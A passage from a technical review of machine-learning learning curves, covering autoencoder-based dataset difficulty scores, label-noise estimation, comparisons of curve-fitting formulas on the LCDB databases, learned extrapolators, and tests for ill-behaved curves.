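A ranking like this requires the same n for every dataset. For example, according to the published fits, CIFAR-10 cut down to 50 images per class would score 0.985, and CIFAR-100 with all 500 images per class would score 0.960. The smaller sample would make CIFAR-10 look harder than CIFAR-100, although it is much easier by both the limits and the scores at equal n.

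Marks and colleagues also use the ratios to find wrong labels, since a mislabelled image should fit some other class better than the one it is labelled as. This works well with about 100 images per class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ability to rank wrong labels above right ones levelled off at around that size. Ranking depends only on the order of the ratios within a dataset, which can stabilise at a much smaller sample size than their average.

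*Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the silhouette score, which measures how much closer an image's features lie to its own class than to the nearest other class. In its comparison of pretrained networks on satellite images, scores from training sets of 210 to 3,150 images ranked the networks in almost the same order as scores from 5,000 images. This is good evidence that rankings based on class separation can be stable in small samples, but it provides little evidence about whether the reconstruction error ratio, a different measure, approaches a limit along any particular curve.

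### Splitting difficulty into two parts

Marks and colleagues extrapolate to find out why a dataset is hard. They start from Ho and Basu's 2002 analysis, which gives three sources of difficulty: the Bayes error, a complicated boundary between the classes, and too few examples. Only the last goes away with more data, so the score at unlimited data should reflect the first two, and the difference between that score and the current one should be due to sample size.

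This method would help someone with a fixed budget. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with Class-Wise Autoencoders* (Corso, 2025) presents it as a way to weigh the likely gain from more data against limits set by the classes themselves. In the satellite study, for example, the classes in the UC Merced dataset were moderately well separated, but a nearest-neighbour classifier had its lowest average accuracy there, 66.5%. The training set had only ten images per class, while the classifier consulted 20 neighbours. More images would help there, even though the separation score looks acceptable.

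The paper writes the contribution of finite sample size as χ̄∞ − χ̄, which has the wrong sign for a score that falls as data are added. The fitted score for CIFAR-100 at 500 images per class is 0.960 and its limit is 0.948, so the formula gives −0.012. It makes more sense to read the contribution as χ̄ − χ̄∞, the amount by which the score would fall with unlimited data. This is 0.012 for CIFAR-100, 0.011 for Stanford Dogs at 154 images per class, and less than 0.001 for CIFAR-10 at 5,000.

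The Stanford Dogs figure inherits all the uncertainty in the limit. With an exponent of 1.5, it would be 0.022 instead of 0.011.

The score also has no natural zero, so it is hard to say what share of the difficulty these differences represent. MNIST has a limit of 0.857 but almost no difficulty, since the best classifier is wrong only 0.13% of the time. Dividing 0.011 by 0.98 would therefore not give the percentage of Stanford Dogs' difficulty that comes from its size. Forecasting accuracy would require converting the score to an error rate, and the only conversion available is the loose relationship across the 19 datasets.

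MNIST also shows that the limit depends on more than the Bayes error and the shape of the boundary. Its record accuracy was the highest of the 19 datasets, but its limit is higher than those of CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and EuroSAT. Perhaps CLIP's features describe photographs better than isolated digits, or perhaps the small autoencoders handle digits less well. In either case, part of the limit comes from the measuring method, just as a classifier's asymptote depends partly on the classifier.

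### Estimating the noise in the labels

More data of the same quality won't fix wrong labels. When Marks and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels, the score rose on all 19 datasets. The ratio is usually below 1 for a correctly labelled image because the numerator is the smallest of all the errors. Mislabelling the image usually moves that smallest error to the denominator, which raises the ratio above 1.

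They estimate the share of wrong labels, η, from the two related ratios mentioned above, whose denominators use the error of a typical wrong class instead of the best one. The first, χ0, is the average of the labelled class's error divided by the average error of the other classes. The second, χ_rand, puts the smallest error of any class in the numerator. If a label is right, the labelled class usually has the smallest error, and the two ratios agree. If it is wrong, the labelled class is in effect a random one, and the first ratio is about 1. Averaging over both cases gives

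χ0 ≈ (1 − η)·χ_rand + η, and therefore η ≈ (χ0 − χ_rand) / (1 − χ_rand).

With χ_rand = 0.70 and χ0 = 0.73, the estimate is 10%. The derivation assumes that errors are few and spread evenly over the wrong classes. Marks and colleagues tested it by adding known amounts of noise to nine datasets and comparing the estimated total with the amount added.

The noise estimate includes ambiguous images as well as mislabelled ones. It may also be unreliable in small samples, because if both ratios start near 1, as χ̄ does, the formula divides one small difference by another. Like the difficulty score, the estimate needs enough images per class for the autoencoders to have specialised.

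### Why the formula fails near 1

Marks and colleagues state in a footnote that their formula describes the data only when the measured scores don't cross 1, and they leave the other cases to future work. They found the curves well behaved from about 20 images per class upward, as long as the score did not oscillate around 1.

The fits are poorest for DeepWeeds (R² = 0.956) and FGVC-Aircraft (R² = 0.943), the only two datasets in the table with limits above 1. R² is at least 0.998 for the other six. Both fitted curves rise, which would mean that the datasets get harder with more images. DeepWeeds rises by 0.0067, from 1.0004 to 1.0071, and FGVC-Aircraft by 0.0039, from 0.9988 to 1.0027. These changes are about 1/23 and 1/39 of the change for CIFAR-10.

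The formula can cross 1 as easily as any other value. But all the curves begin very close to 1, so one that moves away and later crosses 1 must change direction, which a saturating rational function never does. The function can only fit a smooth rise or fall through the middle of the oscillation, and the fitted limit then depends on which part of the oscillation the measurements cover.

Marks and colleagues don't explain why the scores oscillate, so what follows is inference. One probable cause is that the ratio's denominator is the smallest of the rival classes' errors. Suppose that an image's own class and all its rivals have the same expected reconstruction error, and that random differences between the autoencoders add independent noise of 1%. The smallest of nine rival errors will then be about 1.5% below the average, and the smallest of 99 about 2.5% below. Noise alone therefore raises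 the ratio from 1 to about 1.015 with ten classes and 1.026 with a hundred. Both increases are larger than the entire fitted change for either dataset.

This effect can offset the effect of learning. With very few images, the autoencoders are nearly alike and the ratio is close to 1. As they fit their own small samples, they begin to differ by chance, and the minimum selects whichever rival has the lowest error by luck, which raises the ratio. With more images, the chance differences shrink and each autoencoder gets better at its own class, which lowers the ratio. On an easy dataset such as CIFAR-10, learning has a much larger effect than chance, so the curve only falls. If the autoencoders separate the classes poorly, the two effects may be similar in size, and the score can rise and then fall.

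The other probable cause is that the score changes too little. R² compares the scatter around the curve with the total variation in the measurements, so when the curve is nearly flat, even slight scatter lowers R² a lot. Suppose the fits for Stanford Dogs and FGVC-Aircraft both used sizes from 20 images per class up to the full training split, which is about 90 per class for FGVC-Aircraft. The fitted score would then change by 0.0087 for the dogs and by 0.0019 for the aircraft. With identical scatter, the unexplained share of the variation, 1 − R², would be about 21 times larger for the aircraft. The published values differ by a factor of 41, which requires scatter only 1.4 times as large. The low R² for FGVC-Aircraft is therefore mostly due to the nearly flat curve, and the measurements needn't have been unusually erratic.

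Almost half of the fitted change for FGVC-Aircraft also occurs below 20 images per class, where the scores are irregular. Marks and colleagues say that robust extrapolation needs at least 100 images per class, and FGVC-Aircraft has slightly fewer after the split.

A score near 1, such as the limit of 1.0071 for weed species, shows that these autoencoders, each trained on only one class, can't distinguish the classes. A classifier trained on all the classes together might still tell them apart, because it can learn the features that separate them. Even on Places205, where the published record was the lowest of the 19, the best classifier was right more than 70% of the time.

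Replacing the minimum error among the other classes with their average, as in χ0, would remove the bias from selecting a class whose error is lowest partly by chance. But the average includes many classes that nobody would confuse with the image's own, so the ratio would be a weaker measure of the confusions that cause errors.

### How strong the evidence is

The main evidence for the formula is its average R² of 0.986, which measures how well each curve matches the points it was fitted to. With three free constants per dataset and smooth measurements, many S-shaped or levelling-off curves would have a high R², as the near-identical curves for Stanford Dogs suggest. The paper doesn't compare the formula with a power law or an exponential, or test whether a curve fitted to the smaller sizes predicts the results at the largest ones.

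A demanding test of this kind would be to fit the curve to CIFAR-10 measurements of up to 250 images per class, where the curve is about halfway to its limit, and then predict the score at 5,000 per class. Success would support using the formula on datasets such as Stanford Dogs, where the measurements stop at about the same stage. Without such a test, the six good fits are evidence only that the formula interpolates well.

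The choice of datasets is also unclear. Marks and colleagues describe the eight as those with at least 80 images per class. But the eight exclude ImageNet, one of the 19, which has far more images per class (*SubZeroCore* counts 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes). They may have left it out because each point on its curve requires a thousand autoencoders. The evidence for a common exponent therefore comes from only some of the datasets that could have tested it.

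A more serious problem is that the evaluation includes the training images. The autoencoders learn from n images per class, and the score is then an average over the whole training split, including those n images. If the split has N images per class, the score is

χ̄_n = (n/N)·(average ratio on images used for training) + (1 − n/N)·(average ratio on the rest).

An autoencoder usually reconstructs images it was trained on better than other images of the same class. Each training image is used to train only its own class's autoencoder, so this effect lowers the numerator of the ratio but not the denominator. As n grows, the effect applies to a larger share of the images, until at n = N it applies to all of them. The score can therefore fall even if the autoencoders get no better at reconstructing new images.

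For example, suppose the ratio is always 0.97 on new images and 0.95 on training images. The measured score would fall from 0.968 when a tenth of the images are in the training set to 0.950 when all of them are. This drop of 0.018, with no improvement in the autoencoder, is nearly as large as the whole fitted change for Stanford Dogs. The real effect is probably smaller, because an autoencoder that compresses everything to ten numbers can't memorise many images, and its advantage on training images should shrink as n grows. The effect is unlikely to matter much for CIFAR-10, where the fitted change is much larger. But the problem is worst for small datasets, which also most need extrapolation. Setting aside a fixed group of images for evaluation would solve it.

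Training time also changes with n. Marks and colleagues used batches of 64 and allowed up to 20 passes through the data, so an autoencoder trained on more images gets more updates. In ordinary training, 20 passes over 50 images take 20 updates, and 20 passes over 5,000 take about 1,580. Early stopping shortened training in every case, which may have reduced the difference, but it doesn't hold the number of updates constant.

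*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) gives some evidence that the number of updates matters. It studied autoencoders that reconstruct images from pixels, which first learn the patterns that account for most of the variation between pixels, and only later the finer ones that help to recognise objects. Networks with the same reconstruction error could range from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on a ten-class task. The autoencoders here reconstruct CLIP features instead of pixels, so the result may not carry over fully. If it does, part of the S-shape may reflect how long the autoencoders trained. Giving every autoencoder the same number of updates would separate the effect of training length from that of dataset size.

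The number of neighbours in the UMAP term may add a smaller distortion. The default is 40, but when an autoencoder is trained on only 20 or 30 images, no image can have that many neighbours. The training objective therefore changes at the low end of the curve, which determines the formula's starting value and much of its curvature.

Marks and colleagues suggest using the curves to predict how much accuracy a dataset would lose from removing some of its images, or gain from collecting more. They don't test either prediction, though both would be straightforward to check by training ordinary classifiers on the reduced datasets. Accurate predictions would be stronger support than any R².

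A curriculum vitae dated April 2025 (Corso, 2025) lists the paper among reports and manuscripts in review. No one appears to have replicated or revised the fits as of December 2026, so the shared exponent still rests on the original eight curves.

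## Twenty classifiers on about two hundred datasets: which formula predicts best

Marks and colleagues fitted a single formula to their difficulty scores and didn't compare it with any other. For ordinary learning curves, a large study compared formulas using 20 classifiers on 246 datasets. The saturating rational function was among the best at predicting the error at larger training set sizes, but poor fits make it hard to tell the leading formulas apart.

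### The database

For *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) trained 20 classifiers from the Python library scikit-learn on datasets from the public repository OpenML. The smallest training set has 16 examples, and each later one is larger than the last by a factor of √2. Each point on a curve is an average over 25 splits of the data. They drew the training examples independently at each size instead of adding to the previous sample, so an unlucky draw at one size is less likely to affect the next.

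Every classifier kept its default settings at all training sizes, although Viering and Loog's review recommends retuning at each size. Mohr and colleagues also left the features unscaled, which they say may put nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines at a disadvantage. The curves therefore show how off-the-shelf classifiers behave, and a carefully tuned one might level off at a lower error.

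### Fifteen formulas and a baseline

The comparison included 15 formulas from earlier studies and a baseline, last1, which predicts that the error will stay at its last observed value. The number in each name is the number of constants to fit. Some formulas are written for rising accuracy and others for falling error.

| Name | Formula | Mean rank, largest anchor | Mean rank, fitted anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
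| last1 | last observed value | 6.34 | 15.58 |
| lin2 | a·n + b | 14.10 | 12.85 |
| log2 | −a·log n + b | 9.58 | 11.51 |
| ilog2 | b − a/log n | 7.95 | 11.25 |
| pow2 | −a·n^(−b) | 10.32 | 11.89 |
| exp2 | a·exp(−b·n) | 14.89 | 13.65 |
| pow3 | a − b·n^(−c) | 7.26 | 7.67 |
| exp3 | a·exp(−b·n) + c | 8.75 | 8.60 |
| expd3 | c − (c − a)·exp(−b·n) | 8.18 | 7.02 |
| expp3 | c − exp((n − b)^a) | 7.79 | 7.59 |
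| vap3 | exp(a + b/n + c·log n) | 8.66 | 7.04 |
| logpow3 | a / ((n·exp(−b))^c + 1) | 6.86 | 7.60 |
| pow4 | a − b·(d + n)^(−c) | 5.95 | 3.28 |
| mmf4 | (a·b + c·n^d) / (b + n^d) | 6.08 | 2.64 |
| wbl4 | c − b·exp(−a·n^d) | 6.58 | 3.76 |
| exp4 | c − exp(−a·n^d + b) | 6.71 | 4.07 |

The formula mmf4 is the saturating rational function written with a for the starting value y0, b for k, c for the asymptote y∞ and d for the exponent. It is named after Morgan, Mercer and Flodin, who published it in 1975 as a model of how an animal's growth and other responses depend on its intake of a nutrient. The name wbl is short for Weibull, a probability distribution with the same mathematical form as the formula.

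For a falling error, logpow3 is mmf4 with the asymptote fixed at zero. Comparing the two therefore shows how much an adjustable limit helps.

### Which formulas predicted best

Mohr and colleagues fitted each formula to the early part of a curve and measured its squared error at the anchors used in the fit (interpolation), at all later anchors (extrapolation), and at the largest anchor alone. For each fitted curve, they ranked the 16 methods from 1 (best) to 16, then averaged the ranks. Ranks show which method was closer, but not by how many percentage points.

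The four formulas with four constants did better than all those with two or three, both on the anchors used for fitting and at the largest anchor. Extra constants almost guarantee a closer fit to the points used, so only the forecasts are evidence in their favour. The baseline described the fitted points worst of all the methods, but only two formulas, pow4 and mmf4, had a better average rank at the largest anchor.

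The authors name mmf4 as the best formula overall, with wbl4 a close second, but the average ranks in the table put pow4 slightly ahead of mmf4. They base their choice on pairwise Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which take into account the size of the differences as well as how often each formula wins. The two results would be consistent if pow4 often won narrowly but lost by more when it lost. The evidence supports a small group of good formulas more clearly than a single winner.

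The results also depend on how much of the curve goes into the fit:

| Method | Up to 5% of the training data | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| last1 | 7.27 | 7.14 | 6.77 | 6.12 | 5.16 |
| ilog2 | 6.82 | 7.16 | 7.73 | 8.45 | 9.29 |
| pow3 | 7.41 | 7.09 | 7.00 | 7.19 | 7.34 |
| logpow3 | 7.25 | 6.72 | 6.50 | 6.59 | 6.84 |
| pow4 | 6.48 | 6.19 | 5.98 | 5.69 | 5.65 |
| mmf4 | 6.91 | 6.55 | 6.10 | 5.77 | 5.59 |
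| wbl4 | 7.28 | 6.96 | 6.58 | 6.33 | 6.12 |

A fit to the first 5% of the data has to predict the error at 20 times its largest anchor, and a fit to the first 20% at five times. Mohr and colleagues found the formulas hard to tell apart when fitted to only a small part of the curve. At 5%, the two-constant ilog2 even ranks above mmf4. A dataset with 1,000 training examples has only four anchors in its first 5%, as many as mmf4 has constants. The four-constant formulas form a distinct leading group only when the fit includes more than about 20% of the data.

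An adjustable limit also becomes more useful as the fit covers more of the curve. The gap between mmf4 and logpow3 is about a third of a rank at 5% and more than one rank at 80%. Jain and colleagues similarly found that leaving out the offset did little harm to forecasts from a few images per class.

None of these tests measures how accurate the estimated limits are, because the largest anchor is still a finite training set. The formulas mmf4 and wbl4 both predict the last anchor well and with similar accuracy, but they can imply different amounts of improvement beyond it, because far along the curve mmf4 approaches its limit as a power law and wbl4 as a stretched exponential.

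### What went wrong in the fitting

Mohr and colleagues warn that fitting was harder than one might expect and that the results need careful interpretation. The solver sometimes failed to find good constants, so they started it from five random guesses per curve. They also discarded any fit with a mean squared error above 100. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so this removed only fits that missed by more than about ten times that range, and many poor fits could have stayed in the comparison. The formula exp4 needed a different fitting procedure from the rest.

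The formulas exp3 and expd3 are the same curve written in two ways, with a in exp3 standing for a − c in expd3. With perfect fitting, they would always make the same predictions. But their average ranks are 8.75 and 8.18 at the largest anchor, and they differ by more than one and a half places on the fitted anchors. Fitting alone can therefore change an average rank by more than half a place, which is more than the gap between pow4 and mmf4 (0.13) or between mmf4 and wbl4 (0.50).

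The formulas wbl4 and exp4 are also the same curve, except that exp4 forces one coefficient to be positive. Any reported advantage of wbl4 over exp4 is therefore probably due more to the solver than to the shape of learning curves. The large differences between formulas are more reliable. Straight lines and exponentials without an offset probably ranked near the bottom because they cannot level off above zero, rather than because they were fitted poorly.

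### Why earlier studies disagree

Earlier comparisons mostly favoured power laws, and a few favoured exponentials or logarithms. Viering and Loog review studies that reached different conclusions even when they used the same kind of classifier. For decision trees, Frey and Fisher found that a power law fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets, and Last also preferred a power law. But when Brumen and colleagues tested C4.5, a decision-tree program, on 121 datasets, the exponential with offset had the lowest error in 64 cases and the power law with offset in 13.

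The studies disagree partly because they tested different formulas. Frey and Fisher's power law had no offset. Singh compared several learners on four datasets and found that a logarithm fitted best, but didn't include a power law with an offset. Brumen and colleagues used no formula with more than three constants.

The scoring also differed, because Brumen and colleagues measured only how well each formula matched the points used in the fit. Some studies fitted straight lines to logarithms of the data instead of fitting the errors directly. According to Mohr and colleagues, others used only one split of the data into training and test sets, so their curves were noisier.

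The most informative disagreement is with Gu, Hu and Liu, who also tested mmf4 and the Weibull form and scored extrapolation, but found the power law with offset best overall. They used two classifiers on eight datasets, which were larger than those in Frey and Fisher's study. Dataset size may explain the result, because well past the half-saturation size, mmf4 reduces to a power law with offset and its extra constant adds little. The curves in the database begin at 16 examples, where a formula with a finite starting value has more of an advantage.

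The best formula may also depend on the type of problem, as it did for Cohn and Tesauro's networks. A ranking averaged over hundreds of datasets gives a sensible default, but a different formula may be best for a particular problem.

### The same seven points, different limits

The choice of formula also changes the estimated limit when the data come from real experiments. In *SpiderNets*, Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues (2025) trained image networks to predict how frightening people find pictures of spiders. Adults with a fear of spiders rated the dataset's 313 images from 0 to 100. The learning curves show the average absolute difference between the predicted rating and the average human rating, measured on new images with a separate group of raters.

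They measured each network at dataset sizes of 50, 75, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 313 images, with about four-fifths of the images at each size available for training. They then fitted an exponential with offset, giving more weight to the more precise averages. For DINOv2, a transformer, the fitted curve reached 95% of its total improvement by 255 images. They concluded that both transformers they tested were effectively saturated at 313 images, while the two convolutional networks, an older type, had modest room for improvement.

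That conclusion depends on fitting an exponential. The last two columns below show equally weighted refits of each network's seven published averages, using an exponential and a power law with offset.

| Network | Measured error at 313 images | Published exponential limit | Exponential limit, equal weights | Power-law limit, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (convolutional) | 11.04 | 10.45 | 10.9 | 7.6 |
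| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 10.23 | 9.85 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 10.79 | 10.79 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | 9.93 | 9.80 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The power law gives a lower limit for every network because its tail is longer. For DINOv2, it leaves about one point of improvement, while the published exponential leaves almost none. The network with the lowest limit also changes, from DINOv2 with the exponential to ResNet with the power law.

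With equal weights, the power law has the smaller sum of squared errors for all four networks. The exponential limit for ConvNeXtV2 is slightly above the error already measured at 313 images. This suggests that the exponential flattens too early, but seven noisy averages are not enough to establish that the power-law limits are right. The ResNet estimate is especially doubtful because its fitted exponent is only about 0.37, so most of the remaining improvement would come at sample sizes far larger than those measured.

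The choice of formula matters less for someone deciding whether to double the dataset. At 626 images, the published exponential for ConvNeXtV2 predicts an error of 9.9 and the power law 9.8, although their limits differ by about 1.4 points.

### Using the last observed value

When a fit covers 80% of the data, last1, which simply repeats the last measured value, beats all 15 formulas in Mohr and colleagues' tests. It has no constants to fit, and most curves change little over the last stretch. On the curve 0.10 + n^(−0.5), for example, the error is 0.135 at 800 examples and 0.132 at 1,000, so repeating the last value is off by less than half a percentage point. The same value would overestimate the curve's limit, 0.10, by 3.5 points.

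People also use the last value to choose between models. Successive halving, a common search method, trains many candidates on a small budget, drops the worse ones and gives the rest a larger budget. It works well if the candidates' order at a small budget predicts their order at a larger one, but in the database the order often changed. Gradient boosting and random forests, which combine many decision trees, were likely to overtake classifiers that started ahead of them. The perceptron, a simple linear classifier, rarely caught up after a bad start and often lost an early lead.

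A formula that predicts errors accurately may not be the best way to rank candidates. *Building an experimental learning curve database from many configurations* (das Neves Brito, 2025) measured learning curves for 1,000 different settings of gradient boosting on each of ten datasets. When extrapolating these curves, mmf4 was more accurate than a random forest and a baseline, but the random forest ranked the settings better. This can happen because predictions that are all two points too high still give a perfect ranking, while small errors in different directions can reverse the order of two settings with similar performance. The thesis didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

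### Networks that learn to extrapolate

One can train a neural network on many curves to predict how a new one will continue, instead of fitting a formula to each curve. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such network, LC-PFN. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on up to ten million artificial curves.

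To make each curve, they summed three formulas with random weights and constants, then added noise. The formulas were pow3, a version of ilog2 and the Janoschek curve, which has the same form as wbl4. They discarded curves that left the range from 0 to 1 or ended no higher than they began. They trained the network to predict a curve's later values from its start. It outputs a probability for each of 1,000 intervals, so it gives a range of likely outcomes as well as a single forecast.

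The network approximates a Bayesian calculation, which weighs every curve the recipe could produce by how well it matches the observed points. The usual method draws a long series of random samples for each new curve. On artificial curves, LC-PFN gave better probability forecasts than the sampling method and took under 0.1 seconds, while the most accurate version of the sampling method took more than 100 seconds. Training the largest network took about eight hours but only had to be done once.

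These curves show accuracy over passes through a fixed training set, so the results don't directly apply to growing datasets. The network's predictions also depend on the shapes of the artificial curves it was trained on. *Extrapolating Learning Curves* (Cazacu, 2025) reports that it failed on tasks where the real curves had bends missing from the training data. Cazacu also describes a 2024 study in which Viering and others retrained the network on real curves measured at different training-set sizes. The retrained version beat the original in 78–80% of cases when extrapolating such curves.

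Cazacu then compared pow4, mmf4 and wbl4 with an LC-PFN trained on 1.5 million examples made by stretching and compressing real curves. The comparison used version 1.1 of the database, which has more irregular curves. Pow4 ranked first, followed by mmf4, LC-PFN and wbl4. The differences between the three formulas weren't statistically significant, which is further reason not to treat mmf4 as the clear winner.

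LC-PFN ranked second when given 10%, 30% or 50% of a curve, but ranked lower when given more. This makes sense because training on other curves helps most when little is known about the current one. However, the network was trained only on curves with exactly 80 anchors, while the database contains curves of many lengths. Cazacu considers this a serious limitation, so the result is weak evidence against learned extrapolators in general.

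### Seer: maximum likelihood with right and wrong answers

Another approach keeps the formula but changes the fitting method. In the doctoral thesis *Seer*, Kadie (1995) used maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. The thesis is an early study of learning curves, completed more than 25 years before the database.

Ordinary least squares gives every measurement the same weight, but accuracy scatters less near 100% than near 50%. If a classifier has a true accuracy of p, the share of correct answers on k independent test cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. With 20 test cases, the standard deviation is 11 percentage points at an accuracy of 50% and 5 points at 95%. For a run with y correct answers, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

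y·log p + (k − y)·log(1 − p),

where p is now the accuracy the curve predicts at that training-set size. The program Seer adds this up over all the runs and searches for the constants that give the highest total. The curve itself supplies the variance at each point, which avoids the problem of estimating weights from a few repeats.

Kadie also reduced the number of constants to fit. After seeing a single example, a learner can do little better than predict that example's class every time. Its expected accuracy is then the sum of the squared class frequencies, such as 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 when 90% of the examples belong to one class. In the simplest of the models, the class frequencies therefore give the starting value and only two constants remain:

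accuracy = start + (max − start)·(n − 1) / (n − 1 + 2d).

This is the saturating rational function with an exponent of 1, measured from one example instead of zero. The curve approaches max and covers half the distance to it after 2d further examples. The main model bends this curve further by an amount also derived from the class frequencies.

Kadie tested the models with C4.5 on three collections of diagnostic records: soybean diseases, heart disease and hearing problems. In each of 30 trials per collection, Seer used 100 labelled examples to predict the accuracy with almost all the available data (218 to 300 training examples). The main model's average predictions for soybeans and heart disease were within half a percentage point of the measured accuracy. For hearing problems, the average prediction was 74.6% and the measured accuracy was 78.8%. A logistic curve, the standard choice for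 yes-or-no data, overestimated the accuracy in all 90 trials.

The estimated limits varied more than these forecasts. For hearing problems, the standard deviation across trials was 8.6 percentage points for the limit and 6.5 for the predicted accuracy at 218 examples. In the trial with the worst forecast, the estimated limit was 62%, compared with 82% from a fit to the full dataset, which is also an extrapolation. For soybean, the estimated limit was close to 100% even when the curve was fitted to all the data, although the measured accuracy at 300 examples was only 84%.

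All the models in the experiments used maximum likelihood, so the experiments don't show how much it improves on least squares. The binomial variance covers only the random variation from the choice of test cases. Kadie tried adding a constant to account for differences between training sets, but it didn't consistently improve the predictions.

Most of the bad forecasts came from small samples that happened to be unrepresentative, which no fitting method could correct. In the worst heart-disease trial, the curve closely matched accuracies above 80% from the 100 available examples, but training on 290 examples gave only 75%. Repeatedly splitting the same 100 examples can't correct this kind of error.

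## When more data hurts: irregular curves in a large database

The best formulas in the previous section all move in one direction as n grows, so using any of them to estimate a limit assumes that the learner's error does too. Mohr and colleagues concluded that most curves in their database largely behave this way. In *LCDB 1.1*, Cheng Yan, Felix Mohr and Tom Viering rebuilt the database with more closely spaced training-set sizes and stricter tests, and found significant irregularities in about 15% of the curves. On some irregular curves, a formula fits the early measurements very well but gives the wrong limit.

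### The second database

The new database, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, covers 32 learners and 265 classification datasets. Seventy-two of the datasets belong to a curated OpenML collection that leaves out those that are too easy. The added learners include CatBoost, which combines many decision trees; TabNet and RealMLP, two neural networks for tables; and TabPFN v2, a pretrained model for small tables. Yan and colleagues also found that the first database contains curves for fewer than 196 datasets, not the 246 reported.

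Each training set is about 9% larger than the last, compared with 41% in the first database. A dataset with 1,000 training examples therefore has 48 anchors instead of 12, and a narrow peak is less likely to fall between two of them. Each point is again an average over 25 splits of the data. Yan and colleagues ran the learners on the original features and on two rescaled versions, which took about 800,000 hours of processor time.

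### Telling a real rise from noise

Yan and colleagues call a curve well-behaved if it is monotone (the error never rises) and convex (each further example helps less than the one before). To test the first property, they compare every pair of training-set sizes and find the largest rise:

largest rise = max over i < j of [ C(n_j) − C(n_i) ],

where C(n) is the average error at size n. If no pair shows a rise, the curve counts as monotone.

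Noise alone will make almost any measured error curve rise somewhere. Yan and colleagues therefore subtract the error at the smaller training size from the error at the larger one within each of the 25 splits. A real rise should appear in most splits, whereas noise should raise the error in some and lower it in others. A paired t-test compares the average difference with its standard error.

Picking the largest of many rises makes a false alarm more likely. With 48 sizes there are 1,128 pairs, and if the true curve were flat, separate tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 56 false rises. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of pairs. For this curve, the average rise then has to be about 4.7 standard errors to count as significant, instead of 1.7 for a single test.

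Suppose the error rises by one percentage point on average. If the 25 differences have a standard deviation of one point, the rise is five standard errors and counts as real. If their standard deviation is two points, the rise is only 2.5 standard errors, and the curve is still presumed to be well-behaved.

The convexity test compares the errors at three training-set sizes, n_h < n_i < n_j. On a convex curve, the middle error can't lie above the straight line between the outer two. Yan and colleagues find the three sizes where it lies furthest above this line and again apply a corrected t-test. With 48 sizes there are 17,296 such triples, so the middle error has to be about 5.8 standard errors above the line to be significant.

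Whether a curve looks convex depends on how the sizes are spaced. For example, errors of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.30 at 100, 200 and 400 examples form a convex curve. The straight line between the first and last points is at 0.367 at 200 examples, and the measured 0.36 lies below it. Mohr and colleagues treated the sizes as evenly spaced, which makes this curve look non-convex because the second drop is larger than the first.

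Two further tests identify peaking and dipping. For peaking, the middle error of the worst triple must be significantly higher than both outer errors. For dipping, the error at the largest training set must be significantly higher than the error at some smaller one.

These tests err on the side of classifying a curve as well-behaved. They examine only the pair with the largest rise, so they can miss a smaller but steadier rise elsewhere. With Holm's method, a less conservative correction, the share of ill-behaved curves increases from 15% to 19%. However, the t-test treats the 25 splits as independent although they share the same data. This makes differences look more certain than they are, which can inflate the share of ill-behaved curves.

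### Which learners misbehave

The table gives the share of curves with each problem when the features are not rescaled.

| Problem | New database, 72 curated datasets | New database, all 265 datasets | First database, same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not monotone | 9.9% | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| Not convex | 11.5% | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| Either of these | 14.9% | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Peaking | 5.0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
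| Dipping | 6.1% | 6.9% | 4.6% |

At a 5% significance level, up to 5% of well-behaved curves could fail a test by chance. The first database's rates for non-monotone and non-convex curves barely exceed that, while the new database's rates are about twice as high. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the new database's more closely spaced training-set sizes. They also argue that the earlier verdict was premature because Mohr and colleagues compared only neighbouring sizes, which misses slow rises, and never counted how many violations were significant.

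The original statement that the large majority of curves behave well is still true, since about 85% pass. The more useful finding is that the failures are concentrated in a few learners. These are the rates for some of them on all 265 datasets, again without rescaling:

| Learner | Ill-behaved | Peaking | Dipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| TabPFN v2 (210 smaller datasets) | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
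| Random forest | 3.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Nearest centroid | 7.9% | 1.1% | 13.2% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network | 27.9% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 24.5% | 7.2% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | 7.9% | 46.4% |
| TabNet | 74.3% | 42.3% | 4.2% |

Some of the good results come with a qualification, because the designers of TabPFN v2 and RealMLP used some of these datasets during development.

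On the 72 curated datasets, TabNet, the sigmoid support vector machine, and linear and quadratic discriminant analysis produce about 59% of all ill-behaved curves. On average, about 7% of the other learners' curves are ill-behaved, so the overall rate of 15% depends on which learners the database includes. Yan and colleagues say they excluded quadratic discriminant analysis because some of its curves weren't reproducible, but the overall rate still depends on it, since the published rates for individual learners average 14.9% with it and 13.5% without it.

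The peaking and dipping rates also need careful interpretation. A curve that dips must rise somewhere, so it should count as ill-behaved, yet the nearest-centroid classifier has more dipping curves than ill-behaved ones. Yan and colleagues explain that the Bonferroni correction is less strict for the dipping test, which compares each size only with the largest and so involves far fewer pairs. TabNet's peaking rate has a similar problem, since only 17.4% of its curves fail the full monotonicity test.

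A statistically significant violation can still be tiny. The database includes a dummy classifier that always predicts the most common class. On the curated datasets, 74% of its curves are nearly flat and 69% are ill-behaved, so at least 43% are both. Yan and colleagues left the dummy out of the overall rate, but other learners whose error hardly varies between splits could also have tiny violations that count as significant.

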